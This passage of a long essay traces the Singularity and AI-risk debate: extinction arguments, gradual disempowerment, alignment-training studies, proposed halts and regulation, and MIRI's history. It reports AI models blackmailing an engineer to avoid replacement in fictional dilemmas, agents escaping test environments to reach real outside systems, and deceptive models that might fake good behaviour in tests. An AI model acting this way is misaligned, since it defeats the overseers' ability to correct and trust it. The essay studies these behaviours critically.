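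Yudkowsky had also made at least one prediction that could fail. In the discussion under Caplan's post, he wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it continued for two years after an AI passed a very demanding Turing test. To pass, the AI would have to match people at everything they could show in an hour's conversation. People could argue for years about whether a model had passed, which makes this a weak test of his theory.

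Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, with premises that are not fully explained. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thought that it treats open questions as closed. This is the book's main weakness. Near-certain extinction requires near-certainty at every step, and the comparison with evolution cannot provide it. AI developers look inside their models, explain their aims to them and try again after a bad result, although not yet well, and evolution had no equivalent of these steps. The comparison shows that training can go wrong in this way, but not how often it will.

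Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But he added that an overconfident, inconsistent, serial doom-monger can "still be right", and that everyone has a motive to disbelieve such an argument.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how things could go badly without any AI seizing power or hiding its intentions. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. The importance of that dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

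A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them cooperative. Countries that wanted skilled workers had to pay for schools, and Kulveit and colleagues think this investment helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Culture has had a similar limit. An ideology needs people to spread it, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

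AI could remove institutions' dependence on people one job at a time. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human review. Students have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon have, so fewer people will be able to do the work and AI will be harder to do without. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. People may come to prefer AI friends, teachers and entertainers, and AI may write and select more of what they read.

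Ideas could then spread because they suit machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies would adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality had spread partly because AI could reproduce it easily.

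These pressures would reinforce one another. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies grown rich from AI could use their money to influence the law and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, and perhaps richer than ever, but no longer direct what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Either outcome may come with little economic warning. In their simple model, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete.

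This argument is a serious problem for the gradual-abundance view because it holds even if nearly everything that view predicts comes true, including smooth progress, a growing economy and AI products that please their buyers. The market protects people only while they have money to spend, and most get it by working. Institutions can correct mistakes only while they answer to people. Merging with AI may not help either, since a person who left more decisions to the artificial part could outcompete one who did not.

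Gradual disempowerment is also a problem for the rupture view, because there is no single AI to make safe and no moment at which it escapes. Every system might do exactly what its owner intends while people as a whole lose their influence, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

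Some steps in this scenario are also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming, as forecasts of the Singularity do, that technological progress continues without interruption. The obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could slow the process for decades and give people time to write new rules. People who still control powerful AI could also use it to defend their position.

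Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Many of their governments do not need to tax their citizens and give them little attention. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government no longer needs its people's money, although Norway still depends on its people's work. The argument that people would lose bargaining power is convincing, but the claim that this would lead to permanent disempowerment or extinction is much more speculative.

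### What training can change

The best evidence on whether AI inherits good values comes from attempts to correct bad ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid replacement. In one example, a model had the relevant moral concept but did not act on it. It wrote in its reasoning that its plan could count as blackmail, called the plan an ethical grey area, and went ahead because of its assigned goal.

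Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Most of that training was ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI, and this contributed to its bad behavior. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

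Training on another set of examples worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text, although these examples looked quite different from the test. In them, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader check of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

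These results are evidence against the most pessimistic claims about training. Good behaviour carried over to situations that the training did not resemble, and it survived later rounds of training. But it did not come by default. Anthropic had to find the fault, try several remedies and discard an obvious one that improved the test score but little else. A company that stopped at that remedy would have had a reassuring score for a model whose character had barely changed.

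In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught two models from documents describing different principles, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The models ended up with different values, a result that both sides can use. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that the same training examples can produce more than one set of values, but the developers influenced which set they got by explaining beforehand what they wanted.

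Events outside the laboratory were less reassuring. In 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, and Chan and colleagues describe another involving OpenAI's agents.

Anthropic blamed its models' behaviour on biased reasoning and recklessness, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and kept pursuing their task when this could cause harm. This behaviour resembles the indifference that Yudkowsky and colleagues described in 2010. But the models were pursuing goals that people had given them, and Anthropic found that they stayed within the narrow scope of the exercise.

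The cases also show that correction is useful but limited. Anthropic found the faults, told the people affected and changed its practices. But its first search missed an incident from January, which it discovered only in August. It had also described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models, so knowing about them had not been enough to remove them.

### From present models to stronger ones

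*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic rated it "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the later rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was correct, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

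This matters for the dispute because if good values were keeping the risk low, it might stay low as models improved, but protection that comes from weakness shrinks with every new model. About two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, though METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

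Experiments on present models can show that a fault is possible and that a remedy works at today's level of ability. They provide less evidence about systems that could overpower their makers, because nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kutasov and colleagues say they worked mostly with smaller models and have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. They call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem".

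Good behaviour in tests is still evidence that a model is trustworthy, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well a deceptive model could fake it. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be hiding harmful goals. A trustworthy model passes every test, while a deceptive one has a 20% chance of failing each test. After ten passes, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 50% to about 10%. If a more capable deceptive model had only a 1% chance of failing each test, the same ten passes would reduce the chance only to about 47%.

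## What deliberate intervention has meant

People who doubt that AI will turn out well by itself agree that somebody should act beforehand, but they have proposed very different actions. Yudkowsky's first idea of intervention, in 2000, was to hasten the Singularity. Later proposals have aimed to make it safer, postpone it or help society withstand it:

| Proposal | Who acts | On what | By when | What must be true for it to work |
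|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | A small research team | The goals of the first self-improving AI | Before anyone builds an unfriendly one | The team can specify good goals, keep them stable and finish first |
| Giving up research | Scientists, companies and governments | Dangerous fields of research | Before the knowledge spreads | Almost everyone complies, and inspectors catch those who don't |
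| Public regulation | Democratic governments | The values that developers build into AI | Before gaps in intelligence become extreme | AI that follows the rules can keep other AI in check |
| International halt | The United States and China, then other countries | Large training runs, chips and research on algorithms | Before AI can automate AI research | Dangerous AI needs many chips, and governments enforce the limits |
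| Pacing | National governments, preferably together | Automated AI research above a risk threshold | Preparation now, limits at the threshold | Officials can see the threshold coming and act in time |
| Resilience | Governments, companies and citizens | Defences against many kinds of harm | Continuously | Society survives each failure and can recover |

### Friendly AI

Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's main strategy in 2010. Its designers would build a superintelligence that aimed for what was good for people, rather than try to restrain one. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to guarantee the AI's goals, though they did not think anyone could guarantee what it would achieve. They compared it with the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody could tell by inspecting the program that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but they might be able to tell that it searched for winning positions rather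 than losing ones.

The guarantee also had to hold through self-improvement. An AI might change its own code a million times in a row, and every change had to avoid catastrophic effects. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought strong guarantees might be possible because the way a computer chip executes code is almost perfectly predictable.

Choosing the goals was a separate problem. Human values are too complicated to list, and they change. An AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI could instead learn values by watching people and asking them questions. It might then do what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knew.

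This strategy needs no law or treaty, and a small group can start on it immediately. But it fails if a less careful group finishes first. It also assumes that someone can read an AI's goals in its design, which isn't possible with today's neural networks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can adjust a network by hand to give it a particular goal. Alignment researchers still want AI to have good goals, but they now rely mostly on training and testing, without the proofs Yudkowsky hoped for.

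In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered a worldwide treaty to restrict AI. They thought it would be hard to enforce because AI offers benefits and competitive advantages.

### Joy's call to give up research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early call for restriction in a 2000 article for *Wired*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do almost unlimited damage. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level robots by about 2030. He saw no realistic alternative to "relinquishment", which meant that people would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

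Joy modeled his proposal on the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which was followed by an international convention in 1972. Inspectors would check laboratories and computer networks, and scientists would take an oath and report violations. He admitted that nuclear weapons had been easier to control. Bomb tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, and governments could keep military research in national laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit.

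Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable and that society needed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Max More was harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, writing that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology even though it was terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He did not see how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from developing technologies that billions of people needed. He considered voluntary relinquishment a fantasy and enforced relinquishment a "frightening dystopia".

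In his 2005 book, Kurzweil thought only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop progress, and that even then the work would continue underground. He thought trying to stop it would deprive responsible researchers of the tools they needed to build defences, while criminals would keep theirs. He was encouraged that defenders had kept the damage from computer viruses small in an industry with almost no regulation. He wanted governments to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, starting with antiviral drugs.

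But Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment. Nanotechnologists, for instance, could agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and a short moratorium might sometimes be necessary. He and Joy therefore both accepted that some research was too dangerous to pursue freely, but they disagreed about how much to give up.

### Hibbard's call for regulation

Kurzweil's argument for defences did not cover AI, although he considered unfriendly AI an even greater danger than nanotechnology. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, pointed out this gap in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), soon after the book appeared. The review quotes Kurzweil's statement that there is "no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of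 a lesser one. Kurzweil instead wanted society to practise liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, so that the AI growing out of it would share those values. He also trusted an open market more than secret government programmes. He conceded that this strategy was vague and not foolproof.

Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked, "But which of us?", because he thought the wealthy and powerful would get it first. He expected that without regulation, differences in intelligence between people would become larger than those between people and their pets, while people kept all their competitive instincts. He wanted the public to know this and to decide whether to allow it. He argued that nuclear weapons are also built by "us", but nobody concludes that they should be left to an open market. He pointed out that Kurzweil himself, writing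 with Joy that October, had opposed publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

Hibbard also disputed the claim that no technical strategy could work. He argued that developers could design a greater intelligence that did not want to get around the safeguards. This is essentially Friendly AI, except that governments would require it of everyone. Some people would still build machines that broke the rules, and Hibbard wanted compliant AIs to help find and eliminate those machines.

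The proposal depends on regulators telling which AIs comply, which is difficult if a capable AI can behave well during tests and badly at other times. The compliant AIs would also have to stay at least as strong as the others. Hibbard admitted that such defences would be very difficult to build, but he noted that Kurzweil had said the same about defences against nanotechnology and still wanted to build them.

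### An international halt

By 2023, Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, sets out the details. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² operations in advance and let inspectors monitor them. Within 120 days, every country would also have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection.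 Yudkowsky and Soares describe their numbers as best guesses.

Their draft gives control to a new international agency with a 15-member council. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, start with an agreement between only the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), other countries would join later and a technical body would update the limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

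The limit of 10²⁴ operations is lower than what developers already use. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about four times as many. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Limiting computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms need less of it to achieve the same results. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would, after five years, produce a model that initially required about 2.4 × 10²⁶. Home computers might eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances general AI, although they dislike restricting science. They think governments could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since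 probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of proven success in alignment research, expert agreement that the field's methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains an AI that can automate AI research. If such a model already existed, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspection. Counting human experts will also be a less reliable way to detect forbidden research once AI can do that research itself. By August 2026, AI was already completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

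### Watching and pacing automated research

Chan and colleagues propose measures that governments could take without first agreeing to stop: finding out what is happening inside AI companies, gaining the ability to slow or redirect automated research, and preparing society for the effects.

Companies use their best models internally before anyone else sees them, so Chan and colleagues suggest mandatory reports on how much research AI does, how fast it progresses and who oversees it. Companies would also report how they divide spending among human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, much as US nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.

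For the second aim, governments could make further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could make plans with data centre operators for pausing particular research workloads, and require companies to run some systems on networks with no outside connection. For the third, they could write emergency plans, fund medical defences against engineered diseases, and give citizens' groups access to AI good enough to expose abuses of power.

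Chan and colleagues argue that the powers to take these measures would have to exist before the evidence was complete, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. They also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found the word too vague and proposed a definition. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as safety research, defences or spreading existing AI. Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster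 than it does now.

Moving resources once would probably achieve little, because Li and colleagues calculate that the share of AI labour moved to other work would have to keep growing. The threshold is also hard to measure. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested faster progress with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Whether a rule based on the pace of progress applies might therefore depend on whose measurements are used.

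IFP makes 23 interim recommendations. They include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and building a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify how its chips are used. IFP chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out to be safe.

### What governments have done

By December 2026, no government had adopted a halt, but the US government had kept powerful models off the market. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework, explicitly not a licensing requirement, that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at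 the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not explain how the framework worked.

A check 30 days before a model's release would come too late to control automated research, because the company may already have used the model to help build the next one.

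In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and in November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. A US law could stop American companies, but Scher and colleagues estimate that it would gain only about six months unless China stopped too.

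The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU's powers also have a gap where automated research takes place.

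### The cost of delay

Opponents of restrictions argue that delay kills people whom progress would have saved. Kurzweil wrote that a million Americans die for every year that regulators hold up treatments for heart disease. Yudkowsky's early case for haste rested partly on the same argument.

At his figure of 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 55 million more deaths if superintelligence would have prevented every death. There are about 8.3 billion people, so the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Scher and colleagues base much of their case on a 10% chance of extinction. By this measure, eliminating that risk would justify a wait of about 15 years, but not the several decades they are prepared to accept.

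The comparison's assumptions strongly favor speed. It gives no weight to future generations and assumes that superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, although new treatments have to be tested, made and distributed. People would also keep the benefits of existing AI during a halt. Still, the comparison shows that a short pause is much easier to justify than a long one, which requires either a high estimate of the risk or concern for people not yet born.

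### Rivals and the power to stop them

More's objection to Joy, that some country may refuse to stop, also applies to a halt. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no government wants to kill its own people. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them. Leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill them too would have no reason to race. The other powers would threaten force against any who disagreed. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the US strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

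This reply depends on leaders sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. The two concede that a country might gamble on building it if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Many experts' estimates are closer to those odds than to certain death. A leader who believes a rival will build superintelligence anyway can't avoid the danger by abstaining, and may prefer to build it first.

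Inspections could change that calculation by showing each side that the other has stopped. AI is easier to inspect than Joy's technologies in one respect, because training the most powerful models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve and more chips are sold. MIRI has compiled statements showing that China has signalled willingness to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017, but agreeing to talks is a much smaller commitment than accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead over China with tighter chip controls while negotiating with China about shared safety guidelines. A larger lead would give the US more time to act, but it could make China less willing to accept limits that preserve it.

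Enforcing a halt would give governments a great deal of power, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse its ability to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. This is a good argument against leaving AI companies alone, but a weaker one for a halt, because governments could limit a company's power in less drastic ways. The US order to withdraw Anthropic's models shows how quickly a government can apply an existing power to AI. Narrow laws and oversight by several countries would reduce the danger of abuse, as Scher and colleagues suggest, but would also make it harder to respond quickly.

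### Rules for the wrong risk

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought people could not know in advance which technologies to give up. In Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he points out that people still can't agree whether cars have been good or bad for society, even with decades of hindsight.

The history of the Singularity debate supports him. In 2000, Yudkowsky and Joy both worried about self-copying nanotechnology, which still does not exist, and Yudkowsky wanted to speed up AI so that it would arrive first. A law based on Yudkowsky's fears at the time might have subsidised the technology he now wants to ban. Limits on training could also become outdated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that newer models gain some of their ability from computing power used while answering, which a limit on training does not cover.

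The draft treaty tries to address this by letting the head of its agency change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. But an adjustable limit helps only if it measures roughly the right thing. Scher and colleagues also argue that waiting is risky, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a rule that comes after such a model may be useless. Dertouzos's objection applies less to the reporting requirements that Chan and colleagues propose, since governments could use the information to discover that they were worried about the wrong thing.

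### Resilience

Another response is to prepare for many possible failures instead of focusing on one decisive event. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience includes secure computer networks, the ability to produce vaccines quickly, and courts and governments that can respond when something goes wrong. These defences also help against human criminals, and they don't require predicting when the Singularity will happen.

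*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, likewise argues that alignment is not all that matters. Even if developers aligned AI perfectly, people might face new weapons, a dictator with AI police, and disputes over the rights of digital minds, all within a few years. In the article's example, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

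Aligned AI could help with some of these problems, but others would arrive first. Some solutions also have to come early. For example, countries and companies may agree to share power while nobody knows who will win, but the winner would have much less reason to agree. The article therefore recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and building AI tools that help officials make better decisions.

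Scher and colleagues support resilience but do not think it is enough. Some attacks are much cheaper than the defences against them, and engineered diseases may be an example. Even where defenders can eventually win, they may be vulnerable at first, because AI may learn to attack power grids, for instance, before engineers finish securing them. A country can repair its grid after an attack and learn from the experience, but it could not recover in the same way from a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

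## How the disagreement shaped the institutions and language of AI risk

Some of the people who now draft treaties or study how to train AI safely came to the subject through the Singularity Institute, which began in 2000 as a project to build superintelligence. For several years it shared its conferences with Kurzweil, who was also nominally a member of its board. In 2012 it sold the "Singularity" brand to a university that Kurzweil had co-founded. By then its researchers were starting to use other words for what worried them.

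### The Institute's years with Kurzweil

Yudkowsky founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its official purpose changed several times, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Until 2006 the purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2010 it was to work out the theory of safe self-improving AI, build a community of researchers and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology. By 2013 it was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and the Institute would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary".

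The Institute moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a drive that matched up to $100,000 in donations, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisers. The Singularity Summit began at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and ran every year until 2012.

Accounts of who founded the Summit differ slightly. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) credits the Institute. Singularity University's press release announcing its purchase of the conference (2012) first credits the Institute too, but later names Kurzweil and Thiel instead. In *The Singularity Wars*, a short history, Joshua Fox (2013), a supporter of the Institute, writes that the Institute launched the Summit with Kurzweil, which is probably the fairest description.

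In 2009, Kurzweil was one of the Singularity Institute's main attractions, four years after Yudkowsky had accused him of losing sight of the Singularity. In a press release for that year's Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) announced that Kurzweil would present his theories of accelerating change. It described itself as studying "the benefits and risks of advanced technologies", which is much broader than its official purpose. The Summits usually drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a page about the conferences. Past speakers include Diamandis, Bostrom, Hanson, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine.

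Ben Goertzel, who had defended Kurzweil against Yudkowsky in 2002, became the Institute's director of research in 2007. In 2008 the Institute helped start OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build general AI. The Institute was still supporting attempts to build general AI as well as warning about it.

The Institute also listed Kurzweil as a director from about 2007 to 2010. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director in 2011, later wrote in a comment on Fox's history that, apparently through a misunderstanding, Kurzweil didn't know he was on the board for most of that time. Muehlhauser was relying on the minutes of meetings held before he arrived. If he was right, Kurzweil's seat is poor evidence that he helped run the Institute.

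Outsiders had trouble telling the two men's views apart. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 assuming he was a disciple of Kurzweil. Horgan later admitted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview went badly.

### Two organisations with one name

Kurzweil and Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, with money from Google, the software company Autodesk and others. The public heard about it the following February, when the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) described a school at a NASA research centre in California. Graduate students from ten fields would spend nine weeks there learning about one another's subjects and looking for solutions to problems such as poverty, hunger and pandemics.

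This programme fits the gradual-abundance view well, because if technology is going to accelerate anyway, the useful thing is to teach people to apply it. Fox thought the university spent hardly any time on the end of human life as people know it, the subject of Kurzweil's own books. He reported that Yudkowsky called its work "technoyay". Muehlhauser thought the university would object to this, because Kurzweil's Singularity results from accelerating change, and the university was helping people contribute to that change or at least "ride the wave".

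The Institute, meanwhile, had become less interested in general enthusiasm for the future. Muehlhauser explained that it had not found enough people who could think about advanced technology "in non-crazy ways", so Yudkowsky set out to create more. He wrote a long series of essays on reasoning well, and in February 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog on rationality. Many of the Institute's later visiting researchers first heard of the Institute through the blog.

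Singularity University announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org address. The Institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so Kurzweil's university helped pay for Yudkowsky's kind of research. Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of building a movement had been enough, and that the Institute would now spend a much larger share of its money on research. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, would take over the Institute's training in reasoning.

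On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The *Timeline* interprets the new name as a way to keep its distance from wider discussions of the Singularity. MIRI (2013) gave more ordinary reasons. It had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to avoid confusion with the university. Researchers had also said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and the new name suited a shift towards technical work.

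Both explanations can be true. In the university's press release, Muehlhauser said the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the Institute adopted it for the study of self-improving AI. Fox had heard the university's graduates say they had been "at Singularity last week", the way other people say they were at Harvard. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one reader who welcomed the name change thought the word had "pretty much lost its meaning".

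### From "Singularity" to "alignment"

Yudkowsky also stopped using the word "Singularity". He told Horgan that it had become a "suitcase word" that people had packed with too many incompatible meanings. The Institute had already adopted Good's older term, "intelligence explosion", as a replacement. In 2013 it published *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, an introduction by Muehlhauser, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

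Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this vocabulary to a much larger audience. Bostrom had taken part in the Extropians' email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005. In the book's first chapter, he said he would avoid the term "singularity" because people used it in many different senses and it had acquired almost millenarian associations with technological utopia.

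He kept the main argument of the rupture view, including the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. He also kept the question of returns that Yudkowsky had asked in 2013, and put it as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, its growth depends on whether recalcitrance rises faster than the effort. Economists later tried to measure this relationship with *r*, the returns to research effort.

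Bostrom dropped most of what had made the Singularity sound like a prophecy. He gave no date, treated the arrival of human-level AI as very uncertain, and did not rely on Kurzweil's curves. He also replaced Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" with the drier "control problem". According to *The Singularity Prophets*, a critical 2020 essay in Current Affairs, Kurzweil had popularised the idea of superintelligent machines, but Bostrom made the intelligence explosion respectable.

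Goertzel, who had left the Institute by then, was less impressed. He compared Bostrom's book with Yudkowsky's writings and took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation, perhaps even for limiting advanced AI research to a small, government-approved group (Goertzel, 2015). He disliked this because he supported open development.

According to Thorstad's summary, Bostrom's book defines a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days, and a moderate takeoff as one that takes months or years. Other writers used the same words differently, so two people can agree on how fast a takeoff will be but call it by different names. Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which world output first doubles over four years, would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

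The other new word was "alignment". MIRI titled its 2014 research plan *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and the term gradually replaced "Friendly AI". It probably spread because even someone who expects no intelligence explosion can want a chatbot to do what its makers intended, and can test whether it does.

The change also separated questions that "Singularity" had combined. "Takeoff" is about speed and "alignment" is about goals, so a researcher could work on one without holding a view on the other. But "alignment" does not specify whom the AI should be aligned with. Hibbard had raised that problem in 2005, when he asked which of "us" Kurzweil's AI would resemble.

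### Money and laboratories

The largest traceable effect of the rupture view is on charitable giving. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good for others. Thorstad argues that the idea of a Singularity significantly influenced the movement and helped shift donations from global health and development towards preventing catastrophes, such as one from self-improving AI. Longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions, supported the same shift.

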